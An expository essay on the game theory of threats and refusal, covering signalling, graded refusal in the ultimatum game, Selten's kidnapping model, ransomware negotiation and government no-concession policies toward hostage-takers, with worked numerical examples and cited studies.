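Bob does best when he pays but everyone thinks he refuses. Only the undeterred then threaten him, and he pays each of them $1,000, so with u at 0.2 he loses $200 per potential threatener. He would lose $1,000 per potential threatener if they knew he pays, and $2,000 if he refused and they knew it. A target that intends to pay therefore has a good reason to announce that it never will, so Alice learns nothing from the announcement alone.

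*Factors of extortion scenarios* concludes that a rational agent should consider only how strong such signals are. In *Military Threats*, Slantchev finds the same problem in crises between states, where a state that is ready to fight cannot prove it by saying so.

Fearon (1997) distinguishes two kinds of signal that can work in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*. A leader who sinks costs uses up resources immediately, for instance by mobilising troops, and doesn't get them back whatever happens. A leader who ties their hands arranges to suffer a penalty later, but only if they fail to follow through. The penalty Fearon had in mind was the anger of a domestic audience at a leader who backs down.

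Both can be translated into Bob's situation. Suppose some targets cannot pay, perhaps because their own rules forbid it, and others would always pay. Being taken for a refuser instead of a payer saves a real refuser $8,000 per potential threatener, since it would otherwise lose $10,000 to each of them, but saves a payer only $800. A target that publicly burns slightly more than $800 per potential threatener therefore proves that it is a refuser, because a payer would burn more than it saved. Burning the money is expensive and doesn't change the target's later incentives, so someone who prefers paying to being ruined will still prefer it afterward.

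Tying hands does change those incentives. For example, the forfeit of more than $9,000 that would hold Bob to his refusal costs him nothing as long as he refuses, which makes it attractive to targets that would otherwise have paid. With u at 0.05, Bob halves his total loss by binding himself, provided everyone sees him do it. But the threats carried out against him rise from zero to 0.05, assuming threateners spare those who pay.

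Fearon's model has a similar trade-off. Leaders do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, but tying hands creates a greater risk of war. Slantchev explains that a leader who means to follow through loses less by tying hands than by sinking costs, so more leaders tie their hands, and some of them meet an opponent who is just as committed.

In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either signal, but real leaders sometimes do, which Fearon considers a puzzle. Slantchev also doubts that leaders can commit themselves so easily, since it is unclear how a leader could make backing down worse than a war, or why citizens would punish a leader for avoiding one. Slantchev cites a study of crises by Snyder and Diesing, who expected to find many leaders deliberately making it impossible for themselves to back down but found no unambiguous case. And if the opponent doesn't notice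 the commitment, the result can be disastrous for both sides. Similar doubts apply to a firm that stakes its reputation on never paying, since its shareholders might well forgive it for paying $1,000 to save $10,000.

### When proof makes targets worse off

Even perfectly reliable proof can hurt. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, construct a game in which a defender is equally likely to be strong or weak and an attacker chooses between a major attack, a minor attack and none. An AI system that wants to help the defender knows which type it is and can publish proof. The payoffs are as follows, with the defender's first and the attacker's second:

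| Attacker's choice | Payoffs if the defender is strong | Payoffs if the defender is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Major attack | 0, −2 | −10, 3 |
| Minor attack | 2, 1 | 2, 2 |
| No attack | 3, 2 | 3, 0 |

Without the AI system, the attacker doesn't know whether the defender is strong or weak, and expects 0.5 from a major attack, 1.5 from a minor one and 1 from none. It makes a minor attack, and the defender gets 2. With the AI system, a strong defender always reveals its type, because the attacker then stays away and the defender gets 3. The attacker can therefore infer that a silent defender is weak, and launches a major attack against it. The defender gets 3 half the time and −10 the other half, an average of −3.5.

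Mattsson and colleagues prove only that such games exist, and in others proof would help. With refusal, proof can help or hurt targets, depending on how many of them refuse. Suppose all threateners are like Alice, and 60% of targets refuse while the rest pay. If Alice can't tell them apart, she threatens them all, since 60% is below her break-even rate of 2/3. Proof would then save each refuser $10,000 and cost the payers nothing, because they were paying anyway. If 70% refuse and Alice can't tell them apart, she threatens nobody. Once refusers can prove what they are, she treats anyone without proof as a payer and demands $1,000 from each.

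The refusers in this second population gain nothing from the proof as long as Alice knows they make up 70%. If she might think they make up only 60%, each refuser has a strong reason to provide it, regardless of the effect on the payers. In the game of Mattsson and colleagues, the defender would avoid the loss if the AI system could commit in advance to saying nothing, but once the system knows that the defender is strong, it has a strong reason to speak.

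## Unfair offers in the ultimatum game: refusing always or refusing at a set rate

Bob has so far refused every threat at the same rate, whatever the threatener demanded. He could instead refuse larger demands more often, refusing each just often enough that the threatener doesn't benefit from making it. The ultimatum game is a simpler setting for studying this policy. Two strangers play once, with $10 to divide. The proposer names a split, and the responder accepts or refuses it. If the responder refuses, neither gets anything.

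A responder who cares only about money and decides after seeing the offer should take $1, because refusing leaves them with nothing. A proposer who expects this will offer $1 and keep $9. People don't play this way. In *Ultimatum Game*, Yudkowsky (2016) cites experiments in which 85% of proposers offered at least $4 and responders accepted only 20% of $1 offers. CORE Econ's *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas* describes an experiment in which almost half of a group of Kenyan farmers refused offers of 30%.

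Now suppose the proposer knows that the responder refuses anything below $5. A lower offer earns the proposer nothing, so the best offer is $5. The responder gains $4 by being willing to refuse lower offers, and never has to refuse one.

This strict rule has two problems. The same reasoning supports a demand for $9, because a proposer who is sure that the responder will refuse anything less does better to keep $1 than to get nothing. And as Yudkowsky points out, two people who follow the rule but honestly disagree by one cent about what is fair could end up with nothing.

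### A refusal rate for each offer

Yudkowsky suggests graded refusal, in which the responder accepts any offer of $5 or more and refuses lower offers just often enough that the proposer gains nothing by making them. If the responder accepts $4 with probability 5/6, the proposer gets $6 five times out of six, which averages $5, the same as offering half. A slightly lower probability makes offering $4 slightly worse for the proposer than offering half.

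The 5/6 comes from the break-even refusal rate. Compared with an even split, a proposer who offers $4 gains $1 if the responder accepts (G) and loses $5 if the responder refuses (K), so r* is 1/6. For an offer of q dollars, G is 5 − q and K is still 5, so

r* = (5 − q)/(10 − q),

and the responder should accept with a probability just below 1 − r*, or 5/(10 − q). Yudkowsky's formula raises this fraction to the power 1.01, so the proposer's average falls slightly with each step down in the offer. The table compares the results with the acceptance rates of people in one of the experiments that Yudkowsky cites.

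| Offer | Acceptance under graded refusal | Proposer's average | Responder's average | Acceptance by people | Proposer's average against people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | $5.00 | $5.00 | 96% | $4.80 |
| $4 | 83% | $4.99 | $3.33 | 79% | $4.74 |
| $3 | 71% | $4.98 | $2.14 | 45% | $3.15 |
| $2 | 62% | $4.98 | $1.24 | 27% | $2.16 |
| $1 | 55% | $4.97 | $0.55 | 20% | $1.80 |

People refuse offers of $3 or less far more often than deterrence requires. At $4, their refusal rate is close to that of the graded rule. Participants who did well on a test of reflective thinking accepted more of the $4 offers, about 92%. A proposer facing only these participants would earn more on average by offering $4 ($5.52) than by offering half ($4.95).

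Nobody has derived graded refusal from more basic principles, and Yudkowsky presents it as an informal suggestion. The policy assumes the responder can stick to it once the offer has been made, when taking $4 is better than getting nothing. Yudkowsky justifies this with logical decision theory, a family of theories in which an agent takes into account that others may have predicted its decision and acted on the prediction. Someone who rejects those theories would need another kind of commitment, such as a forfeit.

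An earlier essay by Yudkowsky, *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, proposed a version without randomness, in which an agent accepts less than its fair share only if the other side also gets less than its fair share. Suppose two agents would get 12 points each from a fair deal and 8 each with no deal. Under this rule, an agent refuses a deal that gives it 9 and the other side 14, but accepts one that gives it 10 and the other side 11. The other side gains nothing by pressing for the second deal, and both do better than with no deal. Such deals waste less than random refusal. If a proposer who offered $4 could throw away $1.01 of its own $6, it would end up with $4.99, the same as its average under graded refusal, but the responder would get $4 instead of an average of $3.33.

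### Proposers who do not adapt

Suppose a share u of proposers offer $4 whatever the responder's policy, and the rest know the policy and make the offer that earns them the most. These adaptable proposers offer $5 under both strict and graded refusal. Against the proposers who always offer $4, strict refusal destroys the $10 every time, while graded refusal destroys it about one time in six. If u is 0.2, the responder averages $4.00 per game with strict refusal and about $4.67 with graded refusal. Accepting every offer would average only $1.60, because the adaptable proposers would then offer $1.

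Graded refusal is also better than accepting everything as long as fewer than about 86% of proposers always offer $4, whereas strict refusal is better only if fewer than half do.

However, the comparison assumes that adaptable proposers respond to a very small incentive. Compared with offering half, offering $4 costs a proposer about one cent on average under graded refusal and $5 under strict refusal. A proposer who thinks the responder accepts $4 offers 90% of the time expects to make $5.40 and will offer $4. A reader of *Probabilistic Negotiation*, an essay recommending the rule, similarly objects that optimistic proposers can persuade themselves they will be lucky. The responder can allow for such errors by refusing more often. If it accepts only 70% of $4 offers, the proposer averages $4.20 and has a clearer reason to offer half, but the responder's average against fixed proposers falls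 from $3.33 to $2.80.

Other responders can also undermine the rule. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, most responders accept $3 with probability 70%, which gives the proposer an average of $4.90. Some "doves" accept it 90% of the time, which raises the average to $6.30. If the proposer can't tell them apart and more than one responder in 14 is a dove, offering $3 pays better than offering half. The other responders then have to be stricter to deter $3 offers. If a fifth of responders are doves, the rest can accept $3 at most about 67% of the time, and if half are, at most about 53%. Once doves make up about 80%, the others can't deter $3 offers even by refusing all of them. Yudkowsky thinks this might explain why people refuse low offers so harshly.

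### Graded refusal against Alice

A known refusal rate of 67%, just above Alice's break-even rate, deters her as well as full refusal does. If somebody threatens Bob anyway, the lower rate reduces his average loss from $10,000 to $7,030, since he pays a third of the time.

Graded refusal saves Bob about 30% compared with strict refusal, much less than it saves the responder in the ultimatum game. Measured against an even split, a fixed $4 offer costs the responder $5 under strict refusal and about $1.67 under graded refusal. The savings differ because of G/K. A low refusal rate is enough to deter the proposer, who risks $5 to gain $1, but deterring Alice takes a higher rate because she risks $500 to gain $1,000.

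Bob also has to know the threatener's payoffs, because a few threateners with high break-even rates are enough to cancel the advantage of graded refusal. Suppose some threateners have a button that costs only $100 to press. Their break-even rate is 0.91, and they expect to make $263 from each threat against a target that refuses 67% of the time. Suppose also that 5% of potential threateners are undeterred and most of the rest are like Alice. Graded refusal at 67% then has a lower total loss than full refusal only if fewer than about 2% of the population have the cheap button.

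If Bob could recognise which threats are cheap to carry out, he could refuse those more often, but a threatener would then gain by making its button look more expensive to press than it is. If he knows only that Alice's cost is at least $250, he has to refuse more than 80% of the time to be sure of deterring her. If he knows only that carrying out the threat would cost her something, he has to refuse every time to be sure.

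*Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* notes that the threatener's other opportunities also matter. In the ultimatum game, a refused proposer loses the money. If it could take the same $10 to a second responder with the same policy, it would average about $5.82 by offering $4 each time. With enough responders to try, it would almost certainly get its $6, so a refusal rate of one in six would not deter unfair offers.

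A graded policy is also harder to demonstrate to others than a policy of always refusing. A single known payment proves that Bob doesn't always refuse, but it is consistent with his refusing 67% of the time. Someone who had seen 90 of his decisions would typically still misjudge his rate by about five percentage points, which could be enough for Alice to threaten him. Bob also has a strong temptation to pay and falsely claim that the dice roll required it.

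*Probabilistic Negotiation* describes an attempt to use the rule at work. An employee of a financial technology company told a manager the chances that the employee would stay in the job: 100% after the highest performance rating, 90% after an average one, 70% after a below-average one and 50% if the company started a formal improvement plan. The rating was average, so the employee rolled a ten-sided die, got a 6 and stayed. The employee had offered a cryptographic way to check the roll, but the manager thought it unnecessary. Bob would probably need something like it, because Alice has no reason to trust him. Even a policy she could check would not deter her if she had committed herself before learning of it.

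### Whether refusal survives competition

Evolutionary models let strategies spread through learning, imitation or inheritance according to how well they do. Refusal survives in some of these models, for reasons that differ between them, even though a responder who refuses $4 ends up $4 poorer than one who accepts.

Gale, Binmore and Samuelson (1995), in *Learning To Be Imperfect*, simulated a population of proposers and a population of responders who divide a pie of 40 units. Each proposer has a fixed offer, and each responder has a minimum it will accept. Strategies that earn more than average become more common. A small fraction of players, called noise, misread the game and pick a strategy at random. Starting with all strategies equally common, the simulations settled on an offer of 9 units, a little over 20%, when responders were noisier than proposers. When both groups were equally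 noisy, the usual offer was 7, and when proposers were 100 times noisier, it fell to 1, the smallest possible.

Willingness to refuse survives in this model because responders rarely have to act on it. Once few proposers make low offers, responders who would refuse them lose almost nothing, and noise adds such responders as fast as competition removes them. Gale and colleagues expect responders to be the noisier group because they have less at stake when offers are low, and therefore less reason to pay attention.

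A simplified version of the model shows how this depends on the break-even rate. The proposer either splits 4 units evenly or tries to keep 3. Compared with the even split, the low offer gains the proposer 1 unit if accepted and loses 2 if refused, so r* is 1/3. Noise alone pushes responders towards an even mix of refusers and accepters, which is more than enough refusal to deter the low offer. If responders are more than about 5.8 times as noisy as proposers, a population that starts with enough high offers and refusers can keep them. But if a successful low offer earned the proposer 5 units, r* would be 3/5, and an even mix would not deter it. Gale and colleagues find that refusal then disappears, unless the noise itself favours refusing. Refusal sustained by unbiased noise would not deter Alice either, because her break-even rate is above 3/5.

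Gale and colleagues warn against taking the 20% figure seriously, since it changes with the kind of noise. In *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021) make the stronger criticism that the noise itself pushes demands up, because a responder who picks a strategy at random demands about half the pie on average, far more than competition favours. When they instead generated new strategies by slightly changing old ones, the results changed significantly. Both versions also predict that minimum demands become rarer the higher they are, contrary to experimental results.

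*Fairness Versus Reason in the Ultimatum Game* (Nowak, Page and Sigmund, 2000) presents a model in which refusing low offers can benefit a responder. Each of 100 players has an offer to make as proposer and a minimum to accept as responder, and plays each role about 50 times per generation. Players leave offspring in proportion to their earnings, and the offspring's strategies differ slightly from their parents'. If nobody knows what others have accepted, offers and minimum demands both fall close to zero. In another version, a fraction of the players learn of each accepted deal, and a proposer who knows that a responder once took a low offer will offer that responder no more than that amount. Accepting a low offer therefore leads to worse offers later, and as more players learn of each deal, offers and demands rise to nearly half the sum.

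They stop near half partly because Nowak and colleagues exclude players who demand more as responders than they would keep as proposers. Without this restriction, proposers who know everything about the responder end up offering almost the whole sum, which is the earlier problem of the $9 demand. In *Reward and punishment*, Sigmund, Hauert and Nowak (2001) treat the ultimatum game as a special case of punishment, and again find that punishment can produce fair behaviour only with reputation.

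Nowak and colleagues' result better supports refusing threats, because refusal survives in their model by improving later offers. Like deterrence in Bob's case, this depends on others learning of the refusal. But a responder who refuses a low offer gives up only a small gain, whereas Bob loses $10,000 to avoid paying $1,000. A habit of refusing that benefits responders in the ultimatum game could ruin him.

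### Whether a low offer is a threat

If the default is no deal, an offer of $4 is not a threat. A responder who refuses it ends up with nothing, as it would with no deal, so H is zero. If the responder announces that it will refuse $4, carrying that out also leaves the proposer no worse off than with no deal, though the announcement looks more like a threat because refusing costs the responder $4 and the proposer $6.

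The calculation of r* for the ultimatum game used an even split as the default. With that default, a $4 offer is a demand for $1 backed by the possible loss of $5. A player who insists on $5 is asking for nothing extra, while one who insists on $9 is demanding an extra $4. Which side is making the threat therefore depends on what counts as fair. Yudkowsky gets $5 from the Shapley value, a standard formula that divides a joint gain according to what each party contributes, but the other side may use a different standard.

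With graded refusal, the players lose less money to such disagreements. Suppose the proposer thinks $5 each is fair and the responder thinks it deserves $6. Under strict refusal, both get nothing. Under graded refusal, the responder accepts the $5 offer slightly less than four times out of five, and each averages just under $4. If they disagree by only one cent, the responder refuses about one time in 500. The responder gains nothing by pretending to think $6 is fair, as long as the proposer keeps offering $5.

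A proposer who makes whichever offer pays best would give in to the claim, so proposers need a similar policy. Yudkowsky thinks a proposer facing a robot programmed to refuse anything below $9 should offer $9 at most 55% of the time, because offering it more often would give people a reason to build such robots. The same reasoning wouldn't apply to a field that yields an "unfair" amount of grain, because refusing the harvest gives nobody a reason to behave differently.

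People seem to make a similar distinction. In an experiment by Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher that Yudkowsky cites, responders were much more likely to accept $2 when they knew the rules prevented the proposer from offering more. Refusing $2 then could not have taught the proposer to make a better offer.

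## Selten's kidnapping model: a family that never pays

Under graded refusal, the lower an offer, the more likely the responder is to refuse it. *A simple game model of kidnapping* (Selten, 1976) gives a kidnapper a similar rule. The further the family's offer falls short of the ransom demanded, the more likely the kidnapper is to kill the hostage.

The game has six steps:

1. The kidnapper decides whether to take a hostage. If not, the game ends.
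2. The kidnapper demands a ransom, D.
3. The family makes an offer, C, between zero and D.
4. With probability a(1 − C/D), the kidnapper reacts to the offer by killing the hostage. The constant a lies between 0 and 1 and is the chance of a killing if the family offers nothing.
5. Otherwise the kidnapper chooses between releasing the hostage for C and killing the hostage anyway.
6. The police catch the kidnapper with probability q.

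D and q had other meanings in the earlier models. Here D is the ransom demanded and q is the chance of capture. Iqbal, Masson and Abbott (2017), in *Kidnapping model*, set out Selten's payoffs as follows:

| Outcome | Kidnapper | Family |
|---|---|---|
| No kidnapping | 0 | 0 |
| Release, and the kidnapper escapes | C | −C |
| Release, and the police catch the kidnapper | −X | 0 |
| Killing, and the kidnapper escapes | −Y | −W |
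| Killing, and the police catch the kidnapper | −Z | −W |

W is the family's loss if the hostage dies, in the same units as the ransom. X, Y and Z are costs to the kidnapper, and Z is at least as large as X because the punishment for killing is at least as harsh. If the police catch the kidnapper after a release, the family gets its money back. The model leaves out the cost of preparing the kidnapping and the family's distress during the negotiations.

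### Why the killing is not a choice

At step 5 the kidnapper, like Alice with her button, would do worse by carrying out the threat, and so never chooses to kill. Releasing the hostage is worth (1 − q)C − qX on average, and killing is worth −(1 − q)Y − qZ. Releasing is worth more even if the family offers nothing, since a killer who escapes still loses Y and one who is caught is punished at least as severely as if the hostage had been released.

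Selten therefore treats the killing at step 4 as a random outburst rather than a decision. *To pay or not* (Cartwright, Hernandez-Castro and Cartwright, 2019) applies the model to ransomware and shows that all the threatener's bargaining power comes from this step. If a is zero, the kidnapper will take any positive offer, so a high demand isn't believable and there is no reason to kidnap anyone. The family acts on what it believes a to be, so a kidnapper benefits from seeming violent and unpredictable.

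### Solving the game backwards

Since the kidnapper accepts any offer at step 5, the family only has to balance the ransom against the risk at step 4. Suppose it is thinking of offering slightly less than D. Each unit it holds back saves 1 − q on average, because it might have recovered that unit anyway. Each unit also adds a/D to the chance of a killing, which would cost W instead of the expected ransom, (1 − q)D. The family therefore pays in full as long as

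a[W − (1 − q)D]/D ≥ 1 − q,

which is the same as

D ≤ aW/((1 + a)(1 − q)).

If the kidnapper demands more than this, the family's best offer is W/(2(1 − q)) − (1 − a)D/(2a). This offer falls as the demand rises, because each unit of ransom then reduces the risk less. It reaches zero when D is aW/((1 − a)(1 − q)).

The kidnapper's best demand is the highest one that the family will pay in full, aW/((1 + a)(1 − q)). A higher demand would bring a lower offer and a chance of a killing, which the kidnapper doesn't want either. At the best demand, the kidnapper expects to make aW/(1 + a) − qX, so kidnapping pays only if

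aW/(1 + a) > qX.

If a is 0.5, W is 30, q is 0.25 and X is 20, the best demand is 13.3. The left side of the condition is 10 and the right side is 5, so the kidnapper expects to gain from kidnapping. The table shows what happens at other demands, assuming the kidnapper loses 10 on average by killing the hostage (for example, if Y is 4 and Z is 28).

| Demand | Family's best offer | Chance of a killing | Family's average loss | Kidnapper's average gain |
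|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| 13.3 | 13.3 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 20 | 10 | 25% | 13.1 | −0.6 |
| 30 | 5 | 42% | 14.7 | −4.9 |
| 40 | 0 | 50% | 15 | −7.5 |

With these numbers, kidnapping stops being worthwhile if a is 0.2 or less. When families think a killing is unlikely, the kidnapper can't demand enough ransom to make up for the risk of capture.

### A rule of never paying

In Selten's model, the family decides what to offer after the kidnapping. In the following extension, which is not part of Selten's model, the family adopts a rule beforehand of offering nothing.

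A kidnapper who knows that the family never pays stays away, because taking the hostage would mean losing 7.5 on average. A kidnapper who doesn't know this demands 13.3, gets nothing and kills the hostage with probability a. The family's expected loss is then aW, or 15, instead of the 10 it would have lost by paying.

Let s be the share of kidnappings that still occur under the rule. Refusal lowers the family's expected loss if s × aW is less than aW/(1 + a), which means

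s < 1/(1 + a).

In the example the limit is 2/3, so the rule has to prevent more than a third of kidnappings. If kidnappers would kill only 10% of the time when they get nothing, preventing a tenth of kidnappings is enough. If they would kill 90% of the time, the rule has to prevent nearly half. W doesn't appear in the condition because a family that values the hostage twice as much loses twice as much by refusing, but the kidnapper would also have demanded twice as much.

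The share s includes kidnappers who haven't heard of the rule and those whom no rule would deter. Selten also describes a dynamic model in which the number of kidnappings depends on how many profitable opportunities exist and how likely someone is to recognise one. A rule of never paying would reduce the number of these opportunities.

As in the earlier models where threateners spare a target that pays, refusal never lowers the number of deaths. Suppose 100 families each face one potential kidnapping. If they all pay, there are 100 kidnappings, no deaths and a total loss of 1,000. If they all refuse and 20 kidnappings still occur, about 10 hostages die and the total loss is 300. Refusal produces a much lower total loss, but only because W assigns a finite loss to each death.

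### Holding the family to the rule

After a kidnapping, the family does better to break its rule of never paying, since it loses 10 on average if it pays and 15 if it refuses. Cartwright and colleagues therefore doubt that a victim's threat not to pay is credible in a one-off encounter, though they note that a government or firm that expects repeated attacks has more reason to refuse.

A forfeit can bind the family to refuse, but it has to be larger than it first appears. Suppose the family would forfeit 6 if it paid any ransom. It would then refuse a demand for 13.3, because it would lose 16 by paying. But a kidnapper who knows this can demand slightly less than 12, which the family will pay, and still make about 4. The family then loses nearly 15, as much as if it had refused. Since the kidnapper needs an expected ransom of only 5 to cover the risk of capture, the forfeit has to be above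 10 for the family to refuse every demand worth making.

Capping payments can work better than refusing to pay anything. If the family commits to paying at most 6.6, a kidnapper who knows of the cap stays away, because the expected payment of 4.95 doesn't quite cover the risk of capture. A kidnapper who doesn't know of it demands 13.3, and the family offers 6.6. In that case the chance of a killing is about 25%, compared with 50% if the family refuses to pay, and the family's expected loss is 11.3 rather than 15. As with other forms of graded refusal, setting the cap requires knowing the threatener's costs. A kidnapper who would lose only 10 if caught could still expect to make about 2.5 despite the cap.

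The case for refusing is stronger if the kidnapper won't negotiate. If the family can only pay in full or offer nothing, it will pay any ransom up to 20 and lose 15 on average. Refusing leads to the same average loss, so a rule of never paying leaves the family better off if it prevents any kidnappings at all. Cartwright and colleagues conclude that criminals do best not to negotiate. If so, the victims of the most capable threateners lose the least by refusing.

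### When the kidnapper misjudges the family

All hostages survive when families are willing to pay, but only because the kidnapper knows W exactly. Cartwright and colleagues consider a criminal who can't tell two kinds of victim apart. If the amounts they would pay differ enough, the criminal may do best to make a demand that only the wealthier kind will meet.

Suppose W is 30 for 80% of families and 9 for the rest. The kidnapper does best to demand 13.3 from everyone and expects to make 2.5. The poorer families' best offer is zero for any demand above 12, so they offer nothing, and half of their hostages die. That is 10% of all hostages, even though every family is following its best policy. If all families refused to pay, half of all hostages would die, so refusal would lead to fewer deaths if it reduced kidnappings by more than 80%.

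Hostages also die in some real negotiations. According to Anja Shortland's figures in The Economist's *How kidnapping insurance keeps a lid on ransom inflation*, hostages taken for money have a 9% risk of dying during negotiations if they don't have kidnap insurance and a 2% risk if they do.

Ryan, Fokker and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamics of targeted ransomware negotiation*, build this kind of misjudgement into a version of Selten's game. The attacker estimates what the victim's data is worth and demands a ransom. If the victim offers less, the attacker may abandon the negotiations, and the data is then lost. Selten keeps a below 1, so that even a kidnapper who gets nothing may spare the hostage. Ryan and colleagues see no reason to expect similar restraint from criminals who only have to leave files encrypted, so in their model a victim who offers nothing always loses the data.

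An attacker who always estimated the data's worth correctly would do best to reject any offer below the demand. But an attacker who overestimates it gets a low offer and earns nothing by rejecting it. The most profitable attacker in the model's main example therefore accepts some low offers, and rejects an offer of 90% of the demand about 39% of the time. By the model's formulas, about one attack in five ends in a rejected offer. The decryption key also fails 18% of the time after payment, so victims who negotiate as well as they can still lose their data in about 34% of attacks. Victims who never paid would lose their data in every attack, so never paying would reduce the number who lose data only if it prevented about two thirds of attacks. Because the ransoms are so high, it would reduce victims' average total loss if it prevented more than about 15%.

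### Better policing and higher ransoms

In Selten's model, a higher chance of capture, q, raises the ransom. If q goes from 0.25 to 0.4, the best demand goes from 13.3 to 16.7, because the family will pay more when it is more likely to get its money back. Iqbal and colleagues take this as a reason to think that extra policing is less effective than it looks. But the family's expected payment stays at 10, and the kidnapper's expected gain falls from 5 to 2. Once q is above 0.5, kidnapping is no longer profitable. Cartwright and colleagues point out that the ransom rises with q only if the family recovers the money. Otherwise, the best demand is 10 whatever the value of q.

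Iqbal and colleagues change the game by giving the police a different chance of success after a release, q₀, and after a killing, q₁. They also let the family's loss from a killing depend on whether the killer escapes (W₁) or not (W₂). The best demand becomes

[a/(1 + a)] × [(1 − q₁)W₁ + q₁W₂]/(1 − q₀).

The ransom demand rises with q₀, for the same reason as before. It falls with q₁ if the family minds the death more when the killer is still free, because a higher q₁ then makes not paying a little less terrible. Iqbal and colleagues write in one place that a higher q₁ raises the demand, but their formula and concluding discussion give the opposite. They recommend putting extra resources into catching kidnappers who kill, which lowers the ransom and keeps release the better choice for the kidnapper.

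For preventing kidnappings, though, the other chance of capture, q₀, usually matters more. Suppose W₁ is 32, W₂ is 24 and both chances are 0.25. The demand is again 13.3, and the kidnapper's expected gain is 5. Doubling q₁ lowers the demand to 12.4 and the gain to 4.3. Doubling q₀ raises the demand to 20 but lowers the gain to zero. Iqbal and colleagues accept that q₁ is the better deterrent only if the gap between W₁ and W₂ is large enough. In this example, the gap would have to be more than 60, twice the family's average loss from a death.

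A high q₀ is dangerous if q₁ is low, especially for a family that never pays. A released hostage can be a witness, so suppose the police catch 40% of kidnappers after a release and only 10% after a killing, with W at 30 in both cases. With X, Y and Z as before, the kidnapper loses 8 on average by releasing the hostage for nothing and 6.4 by killing. A kidnapper who gets nothing therefore kills every time, instead of half the time. The refusing family loses 30 in each kidnapping that still occurs, but would lose 10 if it paid, so refusal lowers its expected loss only if fewer than a third of kidnappings still occur.

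## Public no-payment rules: hostage-taking and ransomware

A family that refuses to pay a kidnapper helps to prevent later kidnappings, but most of those would have happened to other families, so it gets little of the benefit. A government expects to face many kidnappings, so it has more reason to refuse. In *To Bargain or Not to Bargain*, Lapan and Sandler (1988) asked when a government would want to commit in advance never to negotiate with terrorists.

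In the model that Sandler and Arce (2003) describe in *Terrorism & game theory*, the government first decides how much to spend on deterrence, meaning measures that make a hostage-taking more likely to fail. The terrorists then estimate how likely they are to succeed in seizing hostages and how likely the government is to give in, and they attack if they expect to gain. The game can end with no attack, a failed attack, a concession, or a refusal.

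Let f be the chance that the attack fails and F the terrorists' loss if it does. The other letters have their original meanings, so D is again the cost of conceding. The terrorists attack if

(1 − f)[(1 − r)G − rK] > fF.

The expression in brackets is Alice's calculation from the one-shot game. The rest of the formula accounts for the chance that the terrorists never get any hostages.

In an invented example, G is 10, K is 2 and F is 4. The government loses 10 if it concedes. If it refuses, its loss depends on whom the terrorists have taken and is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 40. The government can attach a penalty to breaking its pledge, and it concedes whenever its loss from refusing would exceed 10 plus the penalty. The terrorists kill their hostages after every refusal.

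| Policy | Refusal rate | Failure rate that deters an attack | Government's average loss per hostage-taking | Hostage-takings that end in killing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pledge | 25% | 64% | 8.75 | 25% |
| Pledge with a penalty of 20 | 75% | 20% | 18.75 | 75% |
| Pledge with a penalty above 30 | 100% | 0% | 20 | 100% |

The pledge can replace much of the spending on security. With a penalty of 20, the government has to make only a fifth of attacks fail, instead of nearly two thirds. But the government loses more than twice as much as before from each hostage-taking that still succeeds, so the pledge has to prevent more than 53% of hostage-takings to lower the government's total loss, and two thirds to reduce the number that end in killing.

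### When the pledge breaks

The government makes the pledge before it knows who the hostages will be. With a penalty of 20, it keeps the pledge for three quarters of possible hostages and breaks it for the most valuable quarter. When it breaks the pledge, it loses 30, whereas a government that had never made the pledge would have lost 10. If the terrorists can choose a hostage from the most valuable quarter, they can count on a concession, and only a failure rate above 71% will deter them.

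Sandler and Arce give two examples of governments that wavered on a pledge not to concede to hostage-takers. The Reagan administration traded arms for the release of three American hostages in 1985–86, and Israel was prepared to exchange prisoners for schoolchildren whom terrorists had seized at Maalot in 1974. Sandler and Arce conclude that a government needs something like a constitutional amendment or a severe punishment to hold it to its pledge.

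Even a pledge that everyone believes may not stop a group that gains from being refused. Suppose publicity makes a refused hostage-taking worth 3 to the terrorists, so K is −3. They will then attack a government that never concedes, unless at least 43% of attacks fail. If they also value martyrdom enough to gain from a failed attack, neither refusal nor security deters them. These groups belong to the undeterred share, u.

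Sandler and Arce list four conditions for the pledge to work: it is credible, everyone has the relevant information, the terrorists gain only from concessions, and deterrence spending is high enough to prevent successful attacks. They doubt all four. In the example above, the last condition is unnecessary if the others hold, because terrorists who are certain of a refusal lose by attacking even when security is poor, but the others usually fail, so security matters.

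### Whether concessions lead to more kidnappings

Since 1973, the United States has publicly refused to make concessions to terrorists holding hostages. That March, the group Black September seized two American diplomats in Khartoum. President Nixon said that the United States would not give in to blackmail, and the group killed both men hours later. *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?* (Jenkins, 2018) finds little historical evidence that the policy has reduced kidnappings. Kidnappers may not know about the policy, may not believe it, or may want something it doesn't affect, such as publicity or a ransom from the hostage's family or employer, which the policy has never prevented.

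A strong effect would also be hard to see in the raw numbers. The Global Terrorism Database, which Jenkins uses, records 356 kidnappings of Americans from 1970 to 2016, or about eight a year, with annual totals ranging from one to 19.

Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, looked for the effect statistically. They compared three groups of countries that differ in how often kidnappers obtain concessions: the United States and Britain, the rest of the European Union, and ten countries that reportedly pay ransoms. Their model treats the monthly number of kidnappings as random variation around an underlying rate, and lets that rate change at dates estimated from the data. Jenkins reports how often kidnappers obtained concessions:

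| Nationality of hostages | 1978–2000 | 2001–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 23.1% | 10.7% |
| Britain | 10.9% | 10.4% |
| European Union without Britain | 18.8% | 21.1% |
| Ten countries that reportedly pay | 20.2% | 23.8% |

Brandt and colleagues estimate that terrorists' negotiation successes encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings in 2001–2013, depending on the group of countries, and 26% to 57% more over the whole period from 1978 to 2013. They find that there would have been more kidnappings of Americans if the United States had conceded more often, but they don't find that the number fell.

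The recorded policies differ less than their reputations suggest. Even for countries that reportedly pay, the data show no concession in about three quarters of cases. Some of these cases probably involved secret payments. If terrorists knew of payments missing from the data, the estimate would tend to understate the effect of paying. But the estimate could overstate the effect if journalists uncover more payments when there are many kidnappings to investigate.

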